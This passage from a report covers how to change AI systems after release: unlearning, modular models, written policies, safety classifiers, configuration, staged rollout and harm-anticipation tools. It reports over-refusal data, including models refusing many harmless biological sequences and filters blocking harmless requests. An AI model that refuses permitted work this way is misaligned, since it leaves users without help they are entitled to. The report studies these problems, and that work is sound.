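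Suppose the model calculates the grade as 3 times the score for spurs plus 2 times the score for narrowing. If it gives an X-ray 0.9 for spurs and 0.5 for narrowing, the grade is 3.7. A radiologist sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and changes its score to 0, so the grade falls to 1. This corrects one patient's result. To change how much spurs count for every patient, the developer would change the 3.

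With this structure, the lender in the earlier example could set the weight on district wealth to zero and leave the weight on income unchanged. But the income score may have come to include information about the district during training, a problem researchers call leakage. The explanation would then look fair even though some of the disputed influence of district wealth remained.

The design needs training data labeled with concepts, and people can correct only those concepts. This is a severe restriction for a general-purpose language model, which deals with far more subjects than anyone could list. Chung-En Sun and colleagues nevertheless built layers of named concepts into language models for classifying and generating text in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024).

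Gradient routing can create a single control without labelling every concept. Cloud and colleagues trained a language model of 303 million weights so that learning to predict the word "California" affected one chosen number in its internal activity. After training, they could raise that number to make the model write about California. The number also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although they had labelled only "California". An operator who used it to change what the model wrote about one state might therefore also change what it wrote about others.

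### How the designs compare

The table compares the designs. Their drawbacks were measured in different tests, so they can't be used to rank the designs. The last column gives the number of weights unless otherwise noted.

| Design | What people can change separately | How to reverse the change | Cost | Largest test described here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SISA | The data in one shard | Retrain with the data, if the company may still use it | Under 2 points of accuracy on simple tasks, up to 19.45 on ImageNet; many models to run | About 1.3 million images |
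| Replaceable store | One document | Put the document back | A search for every request | Already common in commercial products |
| Adapters | One adapter | Attach it again | May learn less than full training | 800 million |
| FlexOlmo | One owner's dataset | Put the expert back | 3.7 points below joint training on the same data; more computation in use | 37 billion |
| Reserved weights (*Beyond Data Filtering*) | One subject, chosen before training | Restore the weights | Equivalent to about 5% of training computation | 254 million |
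| GRAM | Any of several subjects, chosen before training | Switch the module on | General performance of 0.94, against 0.96 with filtering | 5 billion |
| REX | One subject, chosen after the main training | Put the experts back | About 4 to 6 points on MMLU for biology | 35 billion |
| Concept bottleneck | One listed concept | Restore the old score or weight | Concept labels for the training data | Mostly specialised classifiers |

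### Choosing boundaries before knowing what will change

Each of these designs saves work only if the change needed matches a boundary the designers chose. FlexOlmo makes it easy to withdraw a newspaper's articles, but not to remove a false claim that appears in the news, academic and Reddit datasets. The operator would have to either remove all three experts, losing much that nobody objected to, or ask the owners to retrain them.

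In the theory section's example, flexibility was worth 100*p*, where *p* is the chance of a harmful surprise. If only a fraction *q* of surprises match the boundaries between parts, flexibility is worth 100*pq*. With *p* = 0.2 and *q* = 0.25, that is 5 instead of 20, while the drawbacks of the separable design stay the same.

Data owners are an easy boundary to choose, because legal rights over data belong to particular people and organisations, so a developer can expect requests to arrive owner by owner. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest also grouping the data of people who are likely to ask for deletion, such as users in countries where concern about privacy is high. If 18 of 20 requests come from a group whose data fills 2 of the 20 shards, and the other 2 requests fall at random elsewhere, the developer retrains about 4 models, compared with 12.8 if the group's data were spread evenly.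 Bourtoule and colleagues warn that such grouping could make predictions less fair, because people whom a model treats badly may be especially likely to ask for deletion.

The same shards help little if the company has to remove a whole category, such as every photograph of a certain type. Random sharding will have put some examples in every shard, so every model needs retraining. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) adapts SISA to remove whole classes. However, a developer who arranges the shards by class can no longer arrange them by person.

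Documents are harder to divide by subject than by owner. *Beyond Data Filtering* cites a classifier for hazardous biology that caught 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of those it flagged were harmless. Even accurate labels don't separate knowledge that two subjects share. When Jin and colleagues removed hazardous biology, biology and health questions accounted for 57% to 75% of the drop in the MMLU score, though they make up 15% of the test. A hospital using the public model would lose some of the knowledge it needed most.

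The damage can also appear in subjects further from the knowledge removed. Using REX to remove hazardous cybersecurity knowledge from Google's Gemma 4 reduced the model's score on a test of school mathematics from 71.4% to 53.6%. Further training recovered most of the loss, but a developer who had tested only subjects close to cybersecurity would have missed the drop.

With absorption, a developer doesn't have to label every example of a subject correctly. REX goes further by letting the developer choose the subject after the main training, when people may already have found a problem. It still needs a collection of text that represents what should be removed. Such collections exist for virology and cybersecurity, but a habit such as flattering users can appear in answers on any subject, so a developer would first have to work out which training examples had taught it.

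## Experiments on rules and filters outside the model

An operator who wants a model to stop flattering users can often act sooner by changing the instructions, a filter, which model answers, or the tools the system may use, rather than the model's weights. These changes need little or no training, but they work only if the model follows the new rule or other software recognises the cases the rule covers.

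### One rule in five places

After lonely pupils began to confide in the homework assistant, its schools might agree that when a pupil describes personal distress, the assistant should reply kindly and offer to contact the school counsellor. The operator could put this new rule in several places.

The system prompt is the quickest to change. The operator adds two sentences, but the model reads them in every conversation and might start offering the counsellor to pupils who ask about a sad poem. The operator therefore has to test the model on ordinary homework questions as well as distressed messages.

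A separate checking model could read the rule instead. The operator writes a policy that defines distress and gives examples of messages that do and don't qualify. The checking model labels each message, and ordinary software adds the counsellor's details to the reply when the label is "distress".

A conventional filter is a classifier, a model that sorts content into categories. It learns the boundary between categories from labelled examples rather than from the written rule, so a new rule requires new examples and another training run.

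Routing software sends different requests to different models. The operator could send messages from distressed users to a larger, slower model that answers them better, but would first need a reliable way to identify those messages.

Permissions limit what the system can do, whatever the model writes. To let the assistant contact the counsellor, the operator gives it a messaging tool that accepts only the counsellor's address. If the operator relied on an instruction alone to rule out other recipients, and the model broke it once in 1,000 conversations, 50,000 conversations would produce about 50 misdirected messages. The restricted tool would produce none, though it wouldn't limit what the assistant tells the counsellor.

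| Where the rule goes | What people rewrite | What they retrain | What they test again |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | A few sentences | Nothing | Distressed messages and ordinary homework |
| Policy for a checking model | Definitions and examples | Nothing | Messages near the boundary, and any other policies in the same prompt |
| Trained filter | The list of content to catch and to allow | The filter | Missed cases and false alarms |
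| Routing | The condition for using the other model | The classifier that selects messages, if it doesn't know the subject | The selection and the other model's answers |
| Permissions | The tool's settings | Nothing | When the assistant uses the tool, and what it sends |

### Training a model to follow changeable rules

Developers usually train one set of safety rules into a model, and later instructions might not override them. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Safety Alignment*, trained a model to take its safety rules from the system prompt. The rules, called a safety config, describe in plain language what content is allowed and forbidden. One config, for a games company, allowed bloody fight scenes but not severed limbs. Another, for a publisher serving Arab and Islamic regions, ruled out alcoholic drinks.

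The researchers sorted training prompts into eight risk categories and paired each prompt with several configs, some that allowed its risks and some that didn't. They generated answers and gave each an error score, with a large penalty for forbidden content, a medium one for failing to address the question and a small one for risky content that the config allowed. This produced 122,000 pairs of better and worse answers for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The right answer to a prompt changed with the config, so the model had to use the config to answer correctly.

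In the main test, helpful answers scored up to 1 if they followed the config and as low as −1 if they broke it, while refusals scored 0. GPT-4o judged the answers. The comparison below is with the same Llama model without the new training, but with the config and five worked examples in its prompt. The unfamiliar configs involved weapons, drugs and sexual content, which the researchers had kept out of the training set.

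| Configs | Method | Average score | Helpful and within the rules | Helpful but against the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Prompt with five examples | 0.217 | 28.6% | 1.8% |
| Familiar | New training | 0.408 | 52.0% | 5.2% |
| Unfamiliar | Prompt with five examples | 0.141 | 20.2% | 3.0% |
| Unfamiliar | New training | 0.293 | 42.8% | 8.0% |

After training, the model was much more useful under changed rules, but it also broke them more often. Whether this is an improvement depends on how bad the operator considers a violation, and a school would probably reject a trade-off that a games company might accept. The test lets one fully helpful answer cancel out one equally helpful answer that breaks a rule. If an operator thought a violation was more than about seven times as bad as a helpful answer was good, the untrained model would be the better choice on the familiar configs.

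Asking the trained model to check its own answers reduced violations on familiar configs from 5.2% to 3.0%, but it also reduced helpful answers within the rules from 52.0% to 45.5%. In a separate test with five realistic configs and 200 prompts, human judges found that 77% of the trained model's answers were helpful and within the rules, while 8% were helpful but broke the rules.

Fine-tuning can have broad side effects, so Zhang and colleagues also measured general ability. The average over four tests fell only from 75.2 to 74.3. Prompting alone, by giving GPT-4o-mini the config and five examples, lowered its score from 0.281 to 0.222. These models are from 2024, and newer ones may follow written rules better.

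To keep out harmful configs, Zhang and colleagues propose that only authorised people submit them, that the model's provider review and amend them, and that ordinary users get access only to the finished version. A new rule would still take effect without retraining, but only after the provider had reviewed it.

### A separate model that reads the policy

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that judge content against a written policy. A developer supplies the policy and the content, and the model returns a label with its reasoning. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts this approach with a conventional classifier, which has to infer the policy from thousands of labelled examples and needs retraining when the policy changes.

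OpenAI had developed the method for Safety Reasoner, an internal tool. It trained the tool by rewarding judgements that matched those of human experts, and can now change a policy in less time than retraining a classifier would take, though it doesn't give either time. When OpenAI launches a model, it often starts with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns about the risks in use. This limits early harm but also blocks some harmless requests.

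OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes a test that gave models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if every label was right. The larger safeguard model, with about 120 billion weights, scored 46.3%, and the smaller, with about 20 billion, scored 43.6%. The general-purpose models they were fine-tuned from scored 32.5% and 32.1%, and Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%. The scoring is strict, since a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies would score only 47% if its errors were independent. Even so, an operator who needs every label to be right can't rely on any of these models alone.

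On two public sets of moderation examples, the gpt-oss-safeguard models, which read a written policy, did about as well as GPT-5 with reasoning. The larger model's F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, was 82.9% on the first set and 79.3% on the second, compared with 79.8% and 81.0% for GPT-5. OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better than gpt-oss-safeguard. An operator might therefore start with a written policy when a problem appears, and train a classifier once it has enough examples.

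Because the rules are text, other people can write and share them. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) announced a set of ready-made policies on risks to teenagers, which the homework assistant's operator could paste in. If a policy is later corrected, the operator has to replace the pasted copy to get the correction.

### Why routing can block a change

A model that reasons about a policy takes more time and computing power than a small classifier. OpenAI says safety reasoning used up to 16% of all computation in some recent launches. To reduce this computation, the company uses small, fast classifiers to pick out relevant content in areas such as biology and self-harm, and sends only that content to Safety Reasoner.

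Using a fast classifier to select which messages the reasoning model reads can save a lot of compute. If the classifier uses 1 unit per message, the reasoning model uses 50, and the classifier selects 4% of messages, the average is 3 units per message instead of 50. This screening also reduces accuracy somewhat. If the classifier catches 95% of the messages that matter and the reasoning model judges 90% of those correctly, the system correctly handles 85.5% of the messages that matter.

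Routing also means that a policy edit may have little effect. Suppose the homework assistant has a fast classifier for self-harm, and the operator adds loneliness to the reasoning model's policy. Most messages about loneliness will never reach that model, because the classifier wasn't trained to select them, so the operator also has to retrain the classifier. Until then, the operator could send every message to the reasoning model for a few weeks, at a much higher cost, and collect examples for the retraining.

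### Filters retrained from a list of rules

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers combine trained filters with a written list of rules, called a constitution, that sets out categories of permitted and restricted content. For a filter on chemical weapons, the constitution permits explanations of school chemistry but not content about acquiring restricted chemicals.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how developers update the filters when the list changes. A language model writes requests and answers for each category, and other programs translate and paraphrase them to add variety. The developers mix in harmless material and fine-tune two classifiers, one for what users send and one for what the model writes. After each word or part of a word the model writes, the second classifier estimates how likely the full answer is to be harmful, and it stops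 the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Developers who find the filter too strict can move the threshold without retraining, but they have to repeat the whole procedure to add a category.

Listing permitted content matters as much as listing restricted content, because the filter learns from it what not to block. Sharma and colleagues found it essential for limiting unnecessary refusals. Their first prototype refused far too many requests. A later version, trained from a new constitution about chemical weapons, raised refusals in real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. The increase in refusals amounts to about 3,800 per million requests, and Anthropic describes the refused requests as harmless.

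Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a successor system had a refusal rate of 0.05% in real traffic and reduced computation 40-fold. The reduction is relative to another of their own classifiers, so dividing 23.7% by 40 would not give the new system's overhead. The refusal figures also measure slightly different things, since the older one is an increase and the newer one is a rate. The improvement still appears large, although both sets of figures come from the company that makes the filters.

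Building filters that reuse the main model's computations cuts costs but makes later changes harder. Anthropic has tested such filters in place of a separate model that adds about 25% to the cost of each answer. The best version added only as much computation as one more layer of the main model. But these filters depend on the main model's internal activity, so replacing that model would probably mean retraining the filter too. A separate filter that reads only text could stay in place, though its developers would still need to test it on the new model's answers.

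The choice between training a filter and using a model that reads policies depends partly on how often the rules change. Suppose retraining the filter costs $10,000 per rule change, and the policy-reading model costs $0.0005 more per message. A service with a million messages a month would pay an extra $500 a month for the policy-reading model, which is cheaper overall if the rules change more than once every 20 months. A service with 100 million messages a month would pay an extra $50,000, so the rules would have to change more than five times a month for the policy-reading model to be cheaper. This calculation leaves out accuracy and any harm done while the filter is being retrained, which could outweigh both costs.

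### Changing a live product by configuration

LinkedIn has combined many of these parts in the AI system that answers its customers' support questions. In *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) explain that the help articles, products and language models it depends on keep changing, and that writing prompts by hand, as they did before, could take weeks for one line of business.

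In the new design, software assembles the prompt during each conversation, a set of rules determines what goes into the model's context, and a configuration file lists the tools the model may use. Engineers can change all three without redeploying the runtime, the program that runs the conversations. They don't retrain the model either, because support information changes too quickly for that.

The system also searches for better prompts automatically. A program generates candidate prompts, tests them, keeps the best, combines and alters those, and repeats. It treats business rules as fixed requirements and discards prompts that break them. The search typically runs once a week and takes hours to days. A winning prompt must pass tests on past cases and then a staged release, in which only some of the traffic uses it at first. If it fails, the system returns to the previous version.

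LinkedIn tested the new system on live traffic for two weeks, assigning half the users at random to the old support agent and half to the new one.

| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Product and technical questions resolved without a human | 33.7% | 42.7% |
| Cancellations completed without a human | 61.9% | 66.6% |
| Requests sent to the correct human team | 38.2% | 68.8% |

The first two rows cover tens of thousands of conversations in each group, and the third covers 356 labelled decisions in each. Customer satisfaction, response time and the number of moderation incidents did not get worse. These results are good evidence that the new system worked better than the old one over those two weeks, but they aren't evidence that configuration made changes faster or safer, because the new system also had better prompts and a different way of searching for documents. A fixed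 system with the same prompts and search might have done as well during the test.

Smaller tests examined some of the parts separately. Two rounds of the automatic search raised the candidate prompts' average accuracy from 62.6% to 68.0%, and the best prompt's accuracy from 66.7% to 73.3%. The test had only 30 examples, so the best prompt's gain was two correct answers. In another test on 100 support conversations, the full system made unsupported claims in fewer than 0.1% of answers, compared with 4.8% to 6.2% for simpler versions. A language model judged the answers, and its judgments matched human labels 87% of the time.

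The evidence on recovery is weaker. Rebuilding the search index after bad material gets into it can take hours, so operators can redirect questions to a store of documents they know to be safe. Wang and colleagues state that this cut recovery from hours to minutes, but they don't report how many incidents occurred or how long each recovery took. They also credit central configuration with keeping the systems used by separate lines of business consistent, whereas these would diverge if each line kept its own copy of the code. UrbanSim's developers had reached a similar conclusion about keeping each specification in one place.

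### Features that users make for themselves

An operator can also let users make the changes. Sreedhar, Kaul and Chilton (2026), in *Conversational Customization of Productivity Systems*, built an email program whose users asked for new features in ordinary language, and a language model wrote the code. Each feature was a separate module that its user could switch off without affecting the rest of the program. The system submitted the code as a pull request, a proposed change that people can inspect before it joins the main program, but it could also accept changes automatically.

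Eight people used the program with their own email over three days. A settlement analyst turned his financial newsletters into a news terminal, and on the second day added a filter for companies and regions. A law student had the program show emails with approaching deadlines, and it reminded him of several he had forgotten. Participants gave their features an average of 4.38 out of 5 for matching what they wanted and 3.75 for accuracy.

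This flexibility lets people respond to needs that no designer foresaw, but every feature in the study closely resembled one of the examples the researchers had shown at the start. When the code generator got stuck, the researchers passed the request to another coding program, so the study doesn't show how many people could have finished without this help.

Participants noticed several risks. The deadline feature sometimes promoted emails that weren't important. Features that moved messages into separate views might hide valuable ones, such as an email about a cheap apartment or a job interview. One feature sent automatic replies to students, and its user didn't check them. Participants nevertheless reported little concern (1.88 out of 5) about missing important emails. Sreedhar and colleagues caution that the study was short and the tasks were mostly low-stakes.

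The students who received those replies were indirect stakeholders who hadn't chosen the feature and couldn't switch it off. An operator might therefore let people rearrange their own inboxes freely but require confirmation before a user-made feature sends anything.

### Rules that accumulate and conflict

Adding a sentence to a prompt is so easy that operators may add one for every complaint. Each new rule could conflict with any earlier one, so 10 rules make 45 pairs that could conflict, and 40 rules make 780. The homework assistant might have one rule to keep pupils' conversations private and another to tell the counsellor about distress, and the conflict may go unnoticed until a pupil asks the assistant to keep a secret.

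OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* says the models can handle policies of around 10,000 tokens, or word-pieces, but early tests suggested that 400 to 600 work best. Adding more policies to the same prompt reduced accuracy by a small but meaningful amount. The guide advises policy writers to state which rule takes priority when rules conflict, to avoid vague words such as "usually", and to send ambiguous cases to a person. It doesn't publish the tests behind these recommendations.

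Models don't always follow a clear order of priority. OpenAI tested how often models kept to a developer's instruction to withhold a phrase when a user's message conflicted with it. The larger general-purpose gpt-oss model did so 90.9% of the time, and the smaller one 66.1%. The safeguard models made from them did so 78.9% and 43.9% of the time, and OpenAI couldn't explain the drop. The test used conversations, a use OpenAI doesn't recommend for the safeguard models, but the results still show that a model trained to apply written policies can become worse at following other written instructions.

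Operators therefore have to remove rules as well as add them. An operator who records the complaint that led to each rule can later test whether the system still needs it, for instance after replacing the base model. Without that record, deleting an old rule is risky, so the prompt will tend to grow.

### Refusals that no rule change can fix

Rewriting a rule outside the weights, such as a moderation policy, can't help if the model doesn't do the task at all. *GMP* (2026), a test of content moderation under changing rules, found that gpt-oss-20b failed to give a usable response to more than 90% of the items, most often by returning nothing. The experimenters left the model out of their main comparison.

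Refusals can also block a lot of legitimate work. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked models to screen biological sequences for danger. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 82.8% of the toxins and 37.6% of the harmless sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76.4% and 6.6%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none of the toxins and almost none of the harmless sequences.

The figures also depend on how refusals are counted. *BioFirewall* shows that counting them as warnings, instead of leaving them out, changes the measured detection rate about tenfold. A refusal doesn't establish that the model recognised a hazard. Refusals are also hard for an operator to diagnose, because the cause could be the weights, an instruction or a filter, and the user sees much the same message in each case.

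### Releasing a change safely

A channel that delivers corrections to every user within minutes can also spread mistakes that quickly, and prompt changes have gone wrong in live products. Operators guard against such mistakes with version control, automated tests, staged release and rollback.

Version control keeps a record of every version of a file. For an AI product, it has to cover the prompt, policies, filters, documents, tool settings and base model together, because restoring last week's prompt won't restore last week's behaviour if the documents have changed. LinkedIn's system keeps dated snapshots of its document collection so that engineers can repeat an old search. A version history also helps people establish who changed a rule and when, in case someone later has to answer for the result.

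Automated tests catch common faults much better than rare ones. Suppose a new prompt causes a harmful answer once in 5,000 conversations. A test of 500 conversations has about a 90% chance of missing it. If the service handles 100,000 conversations a day, releasing the prompt to everyone would cause about 100 harmful answers in five days. Releasing it to 1% of users would cause about one over the same five days, with a 63% chance of at least one for the operator to find. As a related precaution, LinkedIn's engineers try new methods first in new services with little traffic and extend them to established ones later.

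Staged release is less attractive when the change is an urgent repair. If the old prompt in this example causes harm once in 500 conversations, keeping 99% of users on it for five days will cause about 990 harmful answers, far more than the new prompt's hidden fault would. The operator may do better to release the repair to everyone and watch it closely, or to withdraw the affected feature until the tests are finished.

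There is little direct evidence of how well these safeguards work. In LinkedIn's trial, the new system included staged release and automatic checks, so the results don't show what either contributed. Wang and colleagues don't report how many faulty changes the checks stopped, how many got through, or how often engineers had to roll back. The trial did show that random assignment can detect a change's effect on common outcomes within two weeks. Finding a harm that affects one user in 50,000 would take a much larger trial or a complaint from an affected user.

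## Studies of how designers anticipate and respond

Staged releases and live trials detect a harm only after it has reached somebody. Designers who foresee a harm can prevent it, or make the relevant part of the system easy to change if they can't tell how people will want the harm resolved. Researchers have developed several methods for anticipating harms, but they have much better evidence on how many harms people can list than on whether those harms later occur.

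### Methods for imagining consequences

A value scenario is a short story about a technology in wide use some years after its release. The writer includes indirect stakeholders and harmful effects, which product plans tend to leave out. In 2012, Batya Friedman and David Hendry introduced Envisioning Cards, a deck of prompts about similar concerns (stakeholders, time, values and widespread use). A team picks a card and discusses how it applies to the design.

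Techno-ethical scenarios also allow for changes in people's values. The writer starts from people's current moral views, imagines the arguments the technology would provoke, and works out how those arguments might end. People in the story may come to accept something they first objected to.

ValueMonitor, a program from TU Delft, searches large collections of dated documents for passages about a value and charts how often they appear in connection with a technology. A rise can alert designers that the value is becoming relevant, but only once people have started to write about the subject. The chart also leaves out people who don't publish.

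Suppose the homework assistant's developers write a value scenario before release. In the story, a fifteen-year-old tells the assistant that he is being bullied and asks it not to tell anyone. His parents think the school should have told them. The counsellor thinks pupils will stop confiding if the assistant tells their parents.

The developers can't settle this conflict, and they expect schools to settle it differently and sometimes change their minds. They therefore require that each school be able to change whom the assistant informs, about what, and from what age, within one working day and without retraining. Because this rules out training the answer into the weights, the developers put these choices in a settings file for each school. They also give the messaging tool a list of permitted recipients that the school can edit, and log which settings applied on each date. Before release,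 they can time how long it takes a school administrator to make a change.

The scenario doesn't have to predict who will win the argument. It only has to identify the rule that people will argue about.

### Why researchers seldom look ahead

In *That's important, but* (2023), Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 computing researchers at ten North American universities. All worked on research that had led, or could lead, to systems for the public. All 20 said researchers should consider unintended consequences, and 18 had encountered at least one in their own work, but none looked for them proactively. Do and colleagues count foreseeable effects as unintended consequences, partly because of the objection that the word "unintended" can excuse foreseeable harm.

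The researchers considered consequences mostly when a form such as a grant application or a conference's ethics statement required it. Some relied on their institutional review board, the committee that checks research on human subjects. But US rules bar these boards from reviewing a project's wider effects on society, so the boards weren't making the check these researchers relied on.

Ethics statements have often come too late to affect a design. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) examined statements from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference that introduced them in 2020. Researchers probably wrote most of them towards the end of their projects, partly because the conference announced the requirement when much of the work was well advanced. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) found that researchers put widely varying effort into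 the statements and tended to emphasise benefits.

Participants in Do and colleagues' study said that pressure to publish quickly and the lack of a suitable method made it hard to anticipate unintended consequences. None had used Envisioning Cards or the Tarot Cards of Tech, a similar deck. Some thought harm was unlikely because they meant well or because their work was at an early stage. One language researcher released a demonstration, expecting few people to try it. The public sent it more than a million inputs designed to make it fail, and the researcher spent nights fixing the system and answering critics.

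Thirteen of the 18 people said an unintended consequence had affected a later decision, for example by leading them to alter or abandon a project. They were responding to harms they had already seen, much as Collingridge would have predicted.

A sample of 20 gives only a rough idea of how rare foresight is. Even if Do and colleagues had picked the researchers at random, finding none who looked ahead would be compatible with a true share of up to about 14%. The sample wasn't random, and because the invitation mentioned the subject, people who cared about it may have been more likely to accept, which would make the result more striking. However, university researchers may not be typical of people at companies that employ staff to review products.

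### Tools that prompt people to think of harms

A tool might give people a method for anticipating consequences if they lack one. *BLIP* (Pang, Santy and colleagues, 2024) tested a website, also called BLIP, that uses a language model to find and summarise accounts of harm in technology magazines. Nine researchers in social media, voice assistants or virtual reality listed undesirable consequences of technology in their own field, first from memory, then by searching online, and finally with BLIP. The table gives averages.

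| Source of ideas | New consequences listed | Areas of life covered, out of 10 | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 6.11 | 4.11 | 7.52 |
| Online search | 3.88 | 2.78 | 8.23 |
| BLIP | 7.00 | 5.00 | 10.52 |

Participants always used BLIP last, after they had listed everything that came easily, so seven more consequences is a substantial number. The fixed order also means that the study can't separate the effect of BLIP from the effect of a third attempt with any new reading material. A person who copies a harm from the screen learns something useful without having foreseen the harm.

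The wider range of consequences that participants found with BLIP may matter more than the number. One participant, who had published several papers on mental health and social media, listed mainly health problems from memory and then searched online for more of them. This participant considered privacy, the economy and free speech only when using BLIP. Specialists may be especially likely to overlook harms outside their field.

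In a second test, six doctoral students used BLIP on their own projects. On average, they took 13 minutes and saved 7.67 articles. One was building a feature that adapted a model to its user's preferences, and hadn't thought the feature could have any consequences until they read in an article that too much personalisation might reduce creativity. Only three of the six said they would use the tool on future projects. A robotics researcher felt unqualified to deal with the economic effects the tool raised.

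*Farsight* (2024) reports a stronger experiment, with 42 Google employees who had experience writing prompts. Farsight reads the prompt a developer is working on, shows news of related incidents, and uses a language model to suggest possible uses, affected people and harms. The experiment compared Farsight with a simpler version, Farsight Lite, and with a written guide that combined Microsoft's harm modelling questions with a published list of types of harm.

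Participants first spent up to ten minutes listing harms that an email summariser might cause, without help. The experimenters then assigned them, mostly at random, to use Farsight, Farsight Lite or the guide on a filter for toxic text, with 14 people using each tool. Finally, everyone listed harms for an article summariser, again without help. On average, people who had used Farsight listed 2.42 more harms than in their first list, and those who had used Farsight Lite listed 3.00 more, while those who had used the guide listed 0.14 fewer.

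Unlike BLIP's, this design tests whether people learned something they could use without the tool. It also compares the tool with a realistic alternative. However, the last task came straight after the training, so nobody knows whether the effect would last until a participant's next project.

People also changed how they searched for harms. At first, most asked how the feature might fail, such as by writing a wrong summary. Afterwards, more of them started by asking who would use it and for what, and Farsight in particular led them to consider people who never use the product. Some found the tool discouraging because it presented many possible harms and no way to deal with them.

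### Longer lists and better foresight

In the Farsight study, seven people with experience in responsible AI rated the harms for likelihood and severity, with three people rating each harm. The average ratings didn't change significantly with any of the tools. The experimenters concluded that participants had found more harms of about the same quality.

That conclusion depends on raters who barely agreed with one another. The experimenters measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. Kappa was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. For example, one participant suggested that a wrong summary could damage a journalist's reputation, and the three raters scored the likelihood of this harm at 1, 4 and 3 on a scale from 1 to 4. Ratings this noisy could easily hide a real difference in quality, in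 either direction.

Even reliable ratings would measure only what experts think will happen. Suppose one team lists 10 harms before release and another lists 25 for the same product. Five harms then occur, and each team had listed three of them. Both teams foresaw 60% of the harms that occurred, but 30% of the first team's predictions came true, compared with 12% of the second team's. The second team's extra predictions gave it more to investigate without helping it foresee more of these harms. A longer list is evidence of better foresight only if it contains more of the harms that later occur, or the more serious ones.

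To test this, researchers would have to collect predictions before release and compare them with what happens afterwards. But if a team foresees a harm and prevents it, the prediction will look like a false alarm. Merton similarly pointed out that a prediction can change the behaviour it concerns.

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) comes closer to such a test than the laboratory studies do. It compares the risks that developers report for their models with 967 risks from 43 published frameworks and 869 events in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses. Such a comparison can reveal kinds of harm that developers and researchers tend to overlook. But because it compares whole collections, it can't establish whether the people who built a particular product foresaw the harm it caused.

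Incident records are also incomplete. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes systemic under-reporting of harms from AI, and *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) lists reporting bias as one of the main limits of such records. If each occurrence of a harm has a one in ten chance of reaching a database, a harm that occurs ten times has a 35% chance of never appearing there. A prediction may therefore have been right even if no recorded incident matches it.

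Newer methods vary the material that people work from. *RiskLens* (2026) ranks past incidents by their relevance to a planned product, while *ECHO* (2025) has people in different roles connect biases in AI with the harms that could follow. Collections of past incidents probably help most with harms that have already happened elsewhere. That covers a lot, since many developers repeat one another's mistakes, but such collections are a weak defence against harms from a new kind of product. Developers can sensibly use these tools to decide which rules to keep editable, but it would be a mistake to cut the monitoring budget because the list of harms looks complete.

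### How engineers change and check systems in use

Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, interviewed 35 practitioners and surveyed 267 about unfairness in commercial systems. They found that the remedies researchers proposed addressed only some of the difficulties product teams faced. Many academic methods require a known list of groups and a measure of fairness, but a team responding to a customer's complaint about a product already in use may have neither.

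For *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), Shankar, Garcia and colleagues interviewed 18 engineers who ran machine learning systems in fields such as chatbots, self-driving vehicles and finance. They attributed success in production to velocity, validation and versioning, which roughly mean trying changes quickly, testing them, and keeping track of old versions. These correspond to several of the steps between noticing a problem and reversing a change. The engineers described their work as a continual loop in which monitoring leads to new data and new experiments, so changing a released system was an ordinary part of their job.

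The later paper *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024) is also based on interviews with 18 engineers, apparently the same interviews, and takes its title from one of their complaints. By the sixteenth interview, the researchers were hearing the main themes repeated, which they took as a sign that they had interviewed enough people. Repetition is good evidence that a theme is common, but weaker evidence that the interviews missed nothing. If 5% of engineers would mention a problem, there is about a 40% chance that none of 18 would.

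The fullest account of current practice is *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a study of AI agents. Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed the teams behind 20 agents and surveyed practitioners, including 86 whose systems were in production or pilot use.

Most teams changed their agents by rewriting text. In 14 of the 20 interview cases, teams used the provider's model without further training. Of 53 survey respondents who answered a question about prompts, 79% wrote them by hand, sometimes with help from a language model, and 9% used software that searches for better prompts.

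Teams avoided fine-tuning partly because it made later changes harder. When the provider released a better base model, a team that had fine-tuned the old one would have to pay for training again. Prompts were easier to carry over, but a new model could still break the prompts, tests and software built around the old one, so one team kept old models running alongside new ones. These accounts are consistent with the experiments on negative flips and suggest that some teams pay for extra computing to avoid such flips.

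The teams also limited what an agent could do before somebody checked it. Of 60 respondents, 68% said their agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. One company's agent for diagnosing software failures could write reports but couldn't alter the live system. Other teams ran automatic checks on their agent's changes in an isolated copy of the system before applying them. These limits reduce the harm a surprise does while it lasts, the *h* in the cost formula, even when nobody foresaw it.

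Among 31 respondents, 74% relied on human reviewers for checking and 52% used a language model as a judge, and they often used both. In two of the interview cases, the judge gave each answer a confidence score, and experts then reviewed the low-scoring answers and a random sample of the high-scoring ones. The random sample matters because a judge can be wrong even when its confidence score is high, and reviewing only low-scoring answers would miss those errors.

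Fifteen of the 20 teams had no fixed set of test cases with expected answers. They relied on expert opinion, users' comments, and A/B tests on live traffic. A team without fixed cases can't count negative flips (answers that go from right to wrong) after a model upgrade, and may learn about them from the people affected. Feedback can also be slow. One agent helped clinicians get approval from insurers, and its mistakes came to light only through lost money or delays for patients.

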